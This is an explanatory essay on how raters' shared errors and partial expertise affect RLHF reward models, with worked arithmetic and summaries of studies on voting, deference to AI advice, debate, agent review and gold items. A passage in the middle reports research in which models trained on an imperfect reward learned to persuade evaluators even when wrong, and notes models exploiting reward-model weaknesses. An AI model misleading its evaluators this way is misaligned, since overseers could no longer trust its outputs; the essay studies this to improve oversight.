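Some experts may recognise a poor fit without being asked. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, called the patients "comparable" in 22, mostly outside digestive medicine, and the three physicians agreed much more on the remaining 19. But this was only one doctor, and the specialists who favoured diagnoses from their own field seem to have been less aware of their limits.

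## Whether raters' shared errors survive averaging and reach the model

A company that gives each question to several raters can tolerate many individual errors. If one cardiologist in ten wrongly blames the heart for a patient's breathlessness, the others will usually outvote that one, but if nine in ten make the same mistake, the majority answer will usually be wrong.

The case for training raters and the case against partial knowledge disagree mainly about whether shared errors reach the model. Partially expert raters may well make fewer errors than novices. A critic can accept that and still object that their errors are in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove them and the model learns them.

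### A vote of five

Take the invented raters from before, where a partially expert rater is right on 90% of ordinary items and 10% of misleading ones, and a novice guesses. Five raters of the same kind judge each item without conferring, and the company keeps the majority's choice. If each has a chance $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

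| Raters and items | One rater correct | Majority of five correct |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, any item | 50% | 50% |
| Partially expert, ordinary items | 90% | 99% |
| Partially expert, misleading items | 10% | 1% |
| Experts, misleading items | 85% | 97% |

Voting pushes a group further in whichever direction it already leans. If 200 of 1,000 items are misleading, a vote of five cuts the partially expert raters' total errors from 260 to about 205 but raises their errors on the misleading items from 180 to 198. A vote of five novices still gets only 100 of the misleading items wrong.

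A standard formula gives the number of fully independent raters that a group is worth when the company averages their judgments:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters and $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' errors. For the partially expert raters, $\rho$ is about 0.53, because two raters who share a rule tend to make errors on the same items. Five of them are therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent raters, and a thousand to only 1.9.

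Disagreement among raters also won't show which items are misleading. Two of these raters agree 82% of the time on both ordinary and misleading items, so a company that checks only the items on which its raters disagree would catch the same share of each.

### What the model learns from the vote

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $q$ of raters choose the wrong answer, the best-fitting scores put that answer ahead by $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. When 90% choose it, the gap is about 2.2. A 50–50 split gives a gap of zero, so novices who guess give the reward model no information about which answer is better. Hiring more raters of the same kind makes the estimate more certain but doesn't shrink the 2.2 gap. If the developers train on the majority's choice alone, the gap grows to about 4.8, because this removes the correct minority's choices from the data.

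The last step of RLHF turns this gap into behaviour. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, since otherwise, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in a survey of the statistics of RLHF, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. With only two possible answers, the best the model can do under that penalty is

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} = \frac{P_0(\text{wrong})}{P_0(\text{right})} \times e^{\Delta/\tau}$$

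where $P_0$ is the probability before training, $\Delta$ is the wrong answer's lead in reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows how often the model would be right on a misleading item, with $\Delta$ at 2.2 for partially expert raters and 0 for novices.

| Right before training | After novices' ratings | After partially expert ratings, $\tau = 1$ | After partially expert ratings, $\tau = 0.5$ |
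|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The second row is more troubling because a model that already knew beta blockers suit most patients with stable heart failure could unlearn it from medical students, whereas novices who guessed would not have this effect. With the weaker penalty, the trained model also gives the wrong answer to misleading questions at least as often as the students chose it.

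By the same arithmetic, a model that starts at 50% on ordinary items would rise to 90% or 99%. So if 20% of the items are misleading, a model that starts at 50% on everything still ends up far better with partially expert raters than with novices. Partially expert raters do more harm overall only if the misleading items matter much more than the rest, or if the original model was already good and could lose more accuracy than it could gain.

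### How training can raise the share of misleading items

The 20% figure describes the questions and answers that raters see at the start. Developers often collect ratings in several rounds, and the model that produces the answers changes between rounds.

Suppose the first version of a model produces 800 ordinary errors and 200 misleading ones for every batch of questions. Partially expert raters catch most of the ordinary errors, so training gradually removes those, but it leaves the misleading ones in place or reinforces them. Once training has removed five sixths of the ordinary errors, about 133 remain, and the 200 misleading ones make up 60% of the total, even if the model has learned nothing about its raters.

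If raters then compare each remaining error with a correct answer, the partially expert ones are right

$$0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 42\%$$

of the time, which is worse than a guessing novice. A vote makes this slightly worse still, at 40%, although voting had helped them at the start.

The share of misleading errors rises faster if the model also learns to produce more answers that exploit the faulty rule. If the number of misleading errors doubled to 400, they would make up 60% of all errors once training had removed only two thirds of the ordinary ones. A company that tested its raters in the first round, when they scored 74%, would not discover this unless it tested them again on the newer model's answers.

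Experiments provide some evidence that models learn to exploit the people who judge them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on a perfect one, which was given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. The perfect reward made the models more correct, but people's approval of their outputs rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations from the model trained this way were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. With the imperfect reward, the model learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

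This comparison supports the idea that models learn to mislead because of faults in the reward, not because of training as such. But it changed the reward and did not test the effect of expertise, so it doesn't show whether medical students would be easier for a model to mislead than laypeople, or whether the model would learn the particular rules that students get wrong. The models are also more than two years old.

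### Whether real ratings lean in one direction

All of this depends on raters making errors in the same direction. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the same person rated nearly the same thing twice. The cases come from PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a prompt is. On 100-point scales, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms.

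Some of these inconsistencies look like noise. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Averaging across raters reduces errors like these quite well, because different people's errors tend to cancel out.

Raters who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than less consistent raters did. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. More ratings from the same mix of people would not have corrected this bias, because the inconsistent raters tended as a group to be more lenient.

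It is less clear that the lenient ratings were wrong. Consistent raters aren't necessarily accurate, and a rater who gives every alarming prompt 100 will look both strict and perfectly consistent, so the top of the scale may create part of the link between strictness and consistency. Dropping raters at random would also flip some close votes, so the 13-point gap is better evidence of a lean than the 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out these raters would produce a better reward model.

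The result also doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. The researchers found that people's demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. They didn't compare raters with different amounts of training in a subject, and for many of the prompts it would be hard to say what training is relevant.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) studied a different question, which was where disagreement comes from. They had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of AI responses, and two people judged each pair. Everyone did the task twice, once scoring each response separately and once choosing between the two.

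When the same person scored the two options in a pair separately and also chose between them directly, the scores and the choice gave the same verdict only 60% of the time. Most pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Few pairs were ambiguous in both formats, so much of the disagreement came from the format and the choice of raters.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's study has no verified answers, so it can't show whether raters erred in a common direction. All the raters also came from the same course. The study does show how easily shared errors can remain in a dataset that looks clean. When they removed the pairs with the largest disagreements, agreement on the direct choices rose from 0.43 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A misleading item on which both raters followed the same bad rule would have stayed in, because they would have agreed on it.

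### Novices share errors too

The model above makes novices look better than they are, because it assumes that they guess. Someone who knows nothing about heart failure still has preferences about writing, such as a liking for long, fluent answers.

If novices choose the longer answer 65% of the time, and the longer answer is correct in half the pairs, their overall accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. But they are right on 65% of the pairs where the longer answer is correct and on 35% of the others, and a majority vote of five novices widens the gap to 76% and 24%. A reward model trained on the novices' individual choices learns to score the longer answer about 0.6 points higher, even though it is no more likely to be correct.

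The argument for preferring novices is weaker if they share errors too. The choice then depends on which group's errors are stronger, more common and more damaging. The novices' 65% bias toward length is much weaker than the 90% bias in the example of partially expert raters, but it could affect every question in every field, while a bad rule about beta blockers affects very few questions.

Recent evidence of errors that novices share comes from a study of emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, with instructions to write either as a close friend or as a therapist. Both kinds of reply were comforting, but the friend replies more often endorsed the poster's account of events or judgment of other people, while the therapist replies more often offered another way to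 see things.

The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults, and about three people rated each one. In a subset of 60 replies, two clinically trained raters had both marked 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the laypeople caught 18 of them. Where both trained raters found no endorsement, the lay majority wrongly reported it 14% of the time. So laypeople were much more likely to miss endorsement than to report it wrongly, and taking the majority didn't fix this.

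They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn little preference for either style, and could not learn that one of them agrees with users more.

With only 30 instances, the true share that laypeople catch could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Individual laypeople hardly agreed with one another about endorsement, which suggests that much of their error was random and that a larger panel might do better. The trained raters agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.40. They came from a university's counselling programme, so they may have been partially expert in the sense used here. If so, this is a case of partially trained people noticing something that novices miss. However, the study couldn't have shown the trained raters to be wrong, because it used their judgments as the standard.

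Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a more obvious lean. They compared three communication experts with paid online raters on 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another tries to help. The online raters gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of 21 measures. (Many of the measures overlap, so these aren't 18 separate findings.)

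In one conversation, the helper wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the other person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One of four online raters agreed. The other three thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

The averaged ratings of several online raters agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. Raters with an hour of training also fell short. But they rated different conversations from the untrained raters, so we can't tell whether the training helped, hurt or made no difference.

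Kumar and colleagues also had some ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of the nine measures they could compare, the online raters came closer to these ratings than the experts did. If the aim is to make people feel understood, the online raters' generous scores may be right and the experts' too harsh. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the online raters and the people seeking support both inflate their scores out of politeness. If so, the two groups share an error, and adding more people from either group would not expose it.

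### Panels of AI judges

AI models can judge far more answers than people can, and a company can easily have five of them vote. Voting helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that AI models tended to agree with each other more than people did. In the study by Chi and colleagues, agreement on endorsement was 0.75 between two AI judges from different companies, but only 0.63 and 0.65 between each judge and the trained raters' averaged scores. That may only mean that AI judges are less erratic than people, but it could also mean that they share errors.

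*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on a task that people need training to judge well. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored research proposals written by an AI model, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave one proposal at least two more points out of five than the other. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

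Nineteen AI models scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, narrowly above chance, and the other 18 were within two standard deviations of chance.

With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about 10 percentage points, so a judge that guessed could easily score between 40% and 60%. The true margin is wider, because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. Telling a true score of 60% from guessing would take nearly 200 independent pairs. If 19 models had arbitrary, unrelated preferences, the highest score would typically be about 60% by chance. One reason to think Fable 5's result is more than luck is that it scored only 48% when it had less time to reason. A score slightly below 50% isn't evidence that a judge follows a harmful rule.

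The researchers generated the proposals from short questions, such as how to test defences against attacks that nobody has designed yet. The scoring guide told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals came from the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60% therefore implies that it was right on only about 23% of the other 18 pairs.

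The judge behaved much like the partially expert rater in the model. Preferring the response that best answers the question is a good rule for most of what chatbots do, but here it led the judge to the wrong choice more often than guessing would have. Eighteen pairs are very few, however, and "wrong" means only that the judge disagreed with an experienced researcher. The researchers had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it, which a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought was too little time to form a considered opinion. Some researchers were also judging work outside their own area, so they may have shared errors too.

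*TASTE* also includes a bias that averaging can remove. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging works here because the order bias favours each proposal once. The original question's influence favours the same proposal every time and affected the models in general, so a vote among them would probably have kept it. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

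## What raters do when the model knows more than they do

Many raters now judge models that are right more often than the raters are. When such a rater disagrees with the model, the rater is usually wrong, so a little knowledge could make feedback worse just by making the rater more willing to disagree.

If a model correctly recommends a beta blocker for a patient with stable heart failure, a shop assistant has no reason to object, but a medical student with a half-learned rule may overrule it. If the model recommends ten times the normal dose, the student may well notice, while the shop assistant will probably accept it. The worry is that novices defer to wrong answers and partially expert raters overrule right ones. How much harm each failure does depends on how often the model is right.

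### When overruling the model lowers accuracy

Suppose each question has two possible answers, so a rater who rejects the model's answer chooses the other one. If the model is right with probability $m$, and the rater catches a share $c$ of its wrong answers but overrules a share $f$ of its right ones, the rater's accuracy is

$$m(1-f) + (1-m)c$$

A rater who accepts every answer is right with probability $m$, the model's accuracy. To do better, a rater needs $c/f$ to be greater than $m/(1-m)$, where $c$ is the rate at which they catch wrong answers and $f$ is the rate at which they overrule right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, $c$ must be more than three times $f$. If it is right 95% of the time, $c$ must be more than 19 times $f$.

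The next table uses invented raters.

| Rater | Wrong answers caught | Right answers overruled | Accuracy if model is right 50% of the time | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Novice | 10% | 5% | 53% | 74% | 91% |
| Partially expert | 40% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Expert | 80% | 5% | 88% | 91% | 94% |

With the 75% model, the partially expert rater is less accurate than both the novice and the expert. This rater catches four times as many errors as the novice but also overrules a fifth of the right answers, which are three times as common as wrong ones. With the 50% model, accuracy doesn't dip for the partially expert rater, even though the raters behave the same way. The partially expert rater falls behind the novice once the model is right more than two thirds of the time. When the model is right 95% of the time, even the expert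 is slightly less accurate than a rater who accepts every answer.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a supervisor, though. Someone who accepts every answer scores 75% and tells the developers nothing. Out of 100 answers from the 75% model, the novice rejects about six and the partially expert rater rejects 25. Their objections are equally reliable, since 40% of the answers each rejects are wrong, but the partially expert rater finds ten errors instead of two or three. Treating every one of those objections as a correction does harm, but the company could use them to decide which answers to check again.

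Real experts may catch far fewer errors than the expert in the table. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If those rates held for two-answer questions, the experts' corrections would improve a model's answers only if the model was right less than about 81% of the time. With a more accurate model, they would introduce more errors than they fixed.

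### Trained tutors and laypeople with the same AI advice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested both failures directly. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. After studying guidelines and examples, everyone judged 20 pieces of praise without AI and 80 with advice from GPT-4, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time. The figures for AI advice below are averages over four ways of displaying it.

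| | Tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 30% | 20% |
| Right advice rejected | 18% | 11% |
| Correct with AI | 72% | 75% |

The tutors rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and because most of the advice was right, they were slightly less accurate. Both groups would have done better by accepting all the advice. Written explanations didn't solve the problem, because they made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

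This looks like the dip in the invented table, but without AI, the tutors did no better than the laypeople. Their training may have made them more willing to disagree without teaching them anything useful for this task beyond what everyone learned from the guidelines. The tutors were also much younger, at 22 on average compared with 39. People in both groups spent only about 6 to 13 seconds per judgment. With just two groups, the experiment can't show whether more expert tutors would have recovered the lost accuracy.

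The mammogram experiment with supposed AI suggestions included participants at three levels of experience, and the middle group was not especially likely to overrule correct suggestions. However, all the participants were radiologists.

### Chatting with the model and researching its answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In their first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they chose between two answers, chatted with GPT-3.5 and could then change their answer. Each person's set included exactly three questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

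Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, still significantly below the model's 75%. They correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions the model got wrong. Their overall score implies that they missed about 18% of the questions it got right. The first rate is about twice the second, but it would have to be more than three times the second for participants to do better than accepting all the model's answers.

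Half the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test showed no significant benefit. They did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, so the result needs repeating.

Prior knowledge had little to do with the errors people caught. Only one of the 72 successes came from a participant who reported already knowing the answer. In 20 cases, the model supported the right answer during the chat, so the participant didn't have to overrule it. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. However, the researchers had chosen questions that most people would find difficult, so the experiment is weak evidence of what partial knowledge would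 add.

The second experiment gave people more time and let them search the web. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered up to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their estimates again. Half the participants received a list of AI-written questions to look into. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions the participants answered.

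People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Domain experts later reviewed the lists for questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Doing their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. One participant wrote that nothing they found "specifically disputed" the AI's answer, and concluded that it must be right. Someone with partial knowledge might know better where to look for a contradiction, but they might also stop searching once they found the textbook rule they already believed.

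Another ten people answered the same questions using the web but no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Seeing the answers may have pulled people's scores towards the model's own accuracy, whether they were good or bad at research. If so, it could also hide differences between novices and partially expert raters. But the group without AI was very small, and its members were not randomly assigned.

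Two other projects suggest that showing people a model's output has mixed effects. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing the answers raised their accuracy where the model was right, but not meaningfully where it was wrong. Raters also sometimes overrule a model that is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters with the most effective kind of AI fact-checking help were still right on only 86% of the items that the AI had judged correctly.

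In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect of prior experience in medicine, law or invented languages, but their test was weak. Participants could only answer yes or no about their experience, so a medical student and a surgeon would both count as having professional experience in medicine. The analysis also looked for an effect of medical experience across all the questions, so the questions on law and Lojban would dilute any advantage on surgery. In the main experiment and the no-AI group combined, only 16 people reported medical experience, ten reported legal experience and three had learned an invented language.

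The experiments also used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and leading models in late 2026 are far more capable. A rater would now need to be much more selective about overruling the model than these participants were. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the later version of the work, adds that the growing confidence in wrong answers may not occur when judging is easier, for instance because the raters are experts.

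### Why the gains from teamwork may not last

An earlier sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues had given more encouraging results. On exam questions, people working alone got 57% right, the model got 66% with its best method, and people who could chat with the model got 75%. On the timed reading test, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. The participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which suggested that non-experts could find a stronger model's mistakes by questioning it.

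Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and proposed, as a simpler explanation for the exam questions, that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had produced the gains, longer conversations might have ended in correct answers more often. The reading test showed no such pattern, probably because nobody could know the answers in advance.

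The evidence is indirect. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so talking to the model for longer may not have made anyone less accurate. It may even have prevented some mistakes on those questions.

A rough calculation shows that the simpler explanation could account for the gain. The exam questions had four possible answers. If people know a share $k$ of the answers and guess the rest, an accuracy of 57% alone implies that $k$ is about 0.43. If they trust the model on everything else, and it is right with probability $m$, their accuracy is

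$$k + (1-k)m$$

When asked in the simplest way, the model was right 57% of the time, which gives a calculated score of about 76%. The participants scored 75%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does equally well whether or not people know the answer. Still, the calculation shows that people could have reached this score without judging any of the model's arguments.

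Under this strategy, people improve on the model by $k(1-m)$, because they help only where they know an answer that the model gets wrong. With $k$ at 0.43, the gain falls from 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time to 4 points at 90% and about 1 point at 98%.

Another problem is that some of what partially expert raters think they know is false. A medical student who is right on 90% of the answers they feel sure about would help a model that gets 75% of those questions right, but hurt one that gets 95% right. Much of what students know comes from textbooks, and a model is likely to have learned it too. Specialists may have learned things from practice that models take longer to match, but they too would eventually do harm if they kept trusting their own judgment as often.

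### Debates judged by people with different backgrounds

Debate is one proposal for helping raters judge a more capable model. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers, and the rater decides between them. Researchers often compare this with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two trials with people who couldn't program. They saw a piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. In each trial, five people each judged two debates and two consultancies.

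| Trial | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier code, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder code, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The researchers thought the test was invalid, not that debate had failed. The models' arguments for wrong answers were too weak to mislead anyone. One consultant defended a wrong output by appealing to the code's "abstract" logic, and Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to argue for a wrong answer or switched sides. On harder questions, the models arguing for the right answer also made too many mistakes. The researchers dropped the project in that form.

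Even so, the trials hinted at what complete novices lack. Participants could search the web but rarely did, and several times they searched for a variable name, which is just a label the programmer made up. Someone who had taken a short programming course would probably have known to look up the commands instead. A little knowledge may help raters check an answer even when they don't know enough to judge it directly.

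Newer experiments use stronger debaters but still have no group with partial knowledge of the subject. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 non-experts on topics such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

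A false belief is somewhat like a half-learned rule, and such beliefs can make a group less accurate than guessing. Accuracy started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Debate raised it, which is a hopeful sign for partially expert raters. But people who began with less confidence benefited more, so a medical student who felt sure of a bad rule might gain little. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also grouped people by belief, in this case about COVID-19, and found that debate helped most when people already held mainstream views.

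*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a result for moderately expert judges, but their expertise was experience of judging debates. The researchers manipulated some debates to exploit a bias in the judges, and those with moderate experience followed the bias more often than those with little or a lot. The evidence is weak (p = 0.077). Experience was one of four self-reported measures, and the test fitted a quadratic curve, which can show a peak in the middle that isn't there. Accuracy did not rise with any of the four measures.

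In experiments with AI judges, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. If people are similar, partially expert raters might benefit from debates that complete novices can't follow, but nobody has tested this by giving both groups the same debates.

### How professionals review an AI agent's work

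Raters increasingly have to judge whole pieces of work, which are harder to check than a single answer. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same AI agent on a data-science task. They had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company.

The instructions made clear that the data didn't record which employees had left. By default, the agent made up a stand-in for leaving from some of the data, such as an employee's working patterns, and then used the same data to predict it. The resulting model could appear more than 90% accurate but be useless for predicting who would actually leave.

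Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 had this flaw in their work and didn't notice it. These were four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices. Only two people showed that they understood the problem, and both were expert data scientists.

Four of the eight experts explored the data, steered the method themselves and challenged the agent's output, which none of the 12 novices did consistently. Most novices pasted in the instructions and checked the result superficially, or asked the agent general questions about it. Novices also tended to overstate how closely they would supervise the agent. On questions about what they had built, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, but three experts scored zero after leaving almost everything to the agent.

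The differences in accuracy are far too small to rely on with 20 people. Ma and colleagues also split participants into two groups by self-rated skill and experience. The "novices" ranged from designers with very little data-science experience to software engineers and product managers with a fair amount, who would count as partial experts. The study can't show whether these partial experts reviewed the work better or worse than the designers.

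Participants later reviewed another flawed analysis without AI. Most caught errors that were clear from the text alone, such as leaving out everyone who didn't use the software under study. But nobody noticed that the text interpreted a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a real negative relationship. Participants needed only basic statistics to see the problem, but they had to compare the text with the numbers.

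## How to choose raters and when to pass a question to an expert

A company that needs raters next month can test its own raters on questions like the ones they will judge. It can't wait for researchers to settle whether accuracy dips with partial expertise, and the test is useful under all three views. If half-learned rules do harm, the test shows which raters follow them. If more knowledge always helps, it shows how much each level of training adds. If fit matters most, it shows which raters suit which field. Other policies, such as replacing partially expert raters with novices, help only if one particular view is right.

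### Gold items that can catch a bad rule

Companies can measure their raters by mixing gold items, which are questions with verified answers, into the regular work. If all the gold items are ordinary questions, they won't reveal when a rater has only half-learned a rule. The company also needs to include misleading questions and score them separately.

The invented partially expert rater from earlier is right on 90% of ordinary items and 10% of misleading ones. On 50 gold items, ten of them misleading, this rater gets about 37 right, as does a rater who is right 74% of the time on everything. But the first rater gets 36 of the 40 ordinary items and one of the misleading ones, while the second gets about 30 and seven. The company should give these two raters different work, but it can't tell them apart by their total scores.

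Ten misleading items are enough for a rough check of a rater. A rater who is right on 10% of such items will get two or fewer correct 93% of the time, while someone who guesses will do so only about 5% of the time. The ten items should test ten different rules, because a student who is wrong about beta blockers may know the exceptions to other rules. Scoring raters by broad field, such as heart disease or tax law, is a reasonable compromise, since a precise score for every narrow topic would take over a thousand questions per rater.

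To write a misleading item, an expert can take a textbook rule, find a case where it fails, and write one answer that follows the rule and one that allows for the exception. Some of these items won't mislead anybody, so the company should first try them on a few partially expert raters and on novices. If novices also choose the wrong answer, the answer's length or confident tone may be the cause, and the company learns little about the effect of training from that item.

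*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five ready-made datasets of worked solutions, some correct and some flawed, with experts' notes on the errors. The most useful one here covers 191 hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 drafted a flawed solution to each, and experts, most of them with doctorates, revised most of the drafts to make the errors harder to spot. The experts were asked to aim for errors that would fool non-experts and, ideally, people with some training in the subject.

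The dataset also marks the step where the first error occurs, so a company can ask raters to point to the error and give no credit to someone who rejects a flawed solution for a bad reason. However, the researchers did not test whether people with some training fell for the flawed solutions. The questions are also less suitable for testing AI raters, because they are public and AI models may have seen them in training.

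Another of the five datasets shows how hard it is to verify an answer. Clinicians answered 319 medical exam questions. They could use the internet and took a median of 29 minutes per question. Each clinician agreed with the official answer key only 51–59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether those questions were just difficult, the key was wrong, or the mostly British clinicians followed different standards from the American exam.

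These questions were unusually troublesome because the researchers had picked mostly ones where GPT-4 disagreed with the answer key. Still, a company that copies its gold items from an exam may mark down its best raters. The risk is probably greatest on misleading items, where an outdated key may contain the very rule the item is supposed to test. At least two experts should answer each gold item independently before the company relies on it.

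### "Don't know" and stated confidence

Raters should be able to answer "don't know" without being penalized. If a company gives one point for a correct rating, deducts three for a wrong one and gives nothing for "don't know", a rater does best by giving a rating only when more than 75% sure. *Human-AI Complementarity* asked raters to avoid the option "can't confidently assess" and counted it as an error. That is reasonable in an experiment on accuracy, but a company that did the same would encourage its raters to hide their doubts.

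A "don't know" option doesn't identify raters who feel sure of a bad rule. To find them, the company can ask raters how confident they are in each rating and compare that confidence with their accuracy on gold items. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines confidence as calibrated if answers given with confidence $p$ are correct with probability $p$.

One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a rater's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A novice who guesses and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. A partially expert rater who always reports 90% averages 0.09 on ordinary items but 0.73 on misleading ones.

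This partially expert rater is less accurate than the novice when more than half the items are misleading. Its Brier score, which also takes confidence into account, is worse than the novice's when more than a quarter are. Half-learned rules are therefore a greater risk for a company that plans to act on its raters' confidence than for one that only counts their choices.

### Why disagreement is a poor alarm

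A common rule is to pass a question to an expert when raters disagree. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems for testing AI models, automatically sent a question to a senior expert for a final decision when reviewers disagreed about whether a solution was correct or gave ratings at least two points apart. This rule works well for random slips, but not for errors that raters share.

Suppose five of the partially expert raters judge each item independently. They fail to reach a unanimous verdict on

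$$1 - 0.9^5 - 0.1^5 = 41\%$$

of ordinary items. On misleading items the two probabilities swap places, and the result is the same 41%. Now suppose instead that one partially expert rater works alongside one expert, who is right on 95% of ordinary items and 85% of misleading ones.

| Who rates each item | Disagreement on ordinary items | Disagreement on misleading items |
|---|---|---|
| Five partially expert raters | 41% | 41% |
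| One partially expert rater and one expert | 14% | 78% |

In a batch of 1,000 items, 200 of them misleading, the five similar raters disagree on about 410. Only 82 of those are misleading, the same 20% as in the whole batch. If an expert then decides all 410, about 147 errors remain, compared with about 150 if the company had sent the expert 410 items chosen at random.

The mixed pair disagrees on 268 items, and 156 of them, or 58%, are misleading. That is a far better alarm.

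Both calculations assume that raters' errors are independent within each kind of item. This is optimistic for the five similar raters. If they all learned the same rule from the same lecture, they might never disagree on misleading items, and the expert would see only ordinary ones. The mixed pair's disagreement rate depends more on how accurate the expert is. If the expert is right on only 40% of misleading items, the pair disagrees on 42% of them instead of 78%.

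The main drawback of mixed pairs is the cost, because an expert has to rate every item. The company could then use the expert's ratings alone, which are 93% correct. Expert time can be very expensive for long pieces of work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists spent 469 hours on 109 assessments of peer reviews, or more than four hours each.

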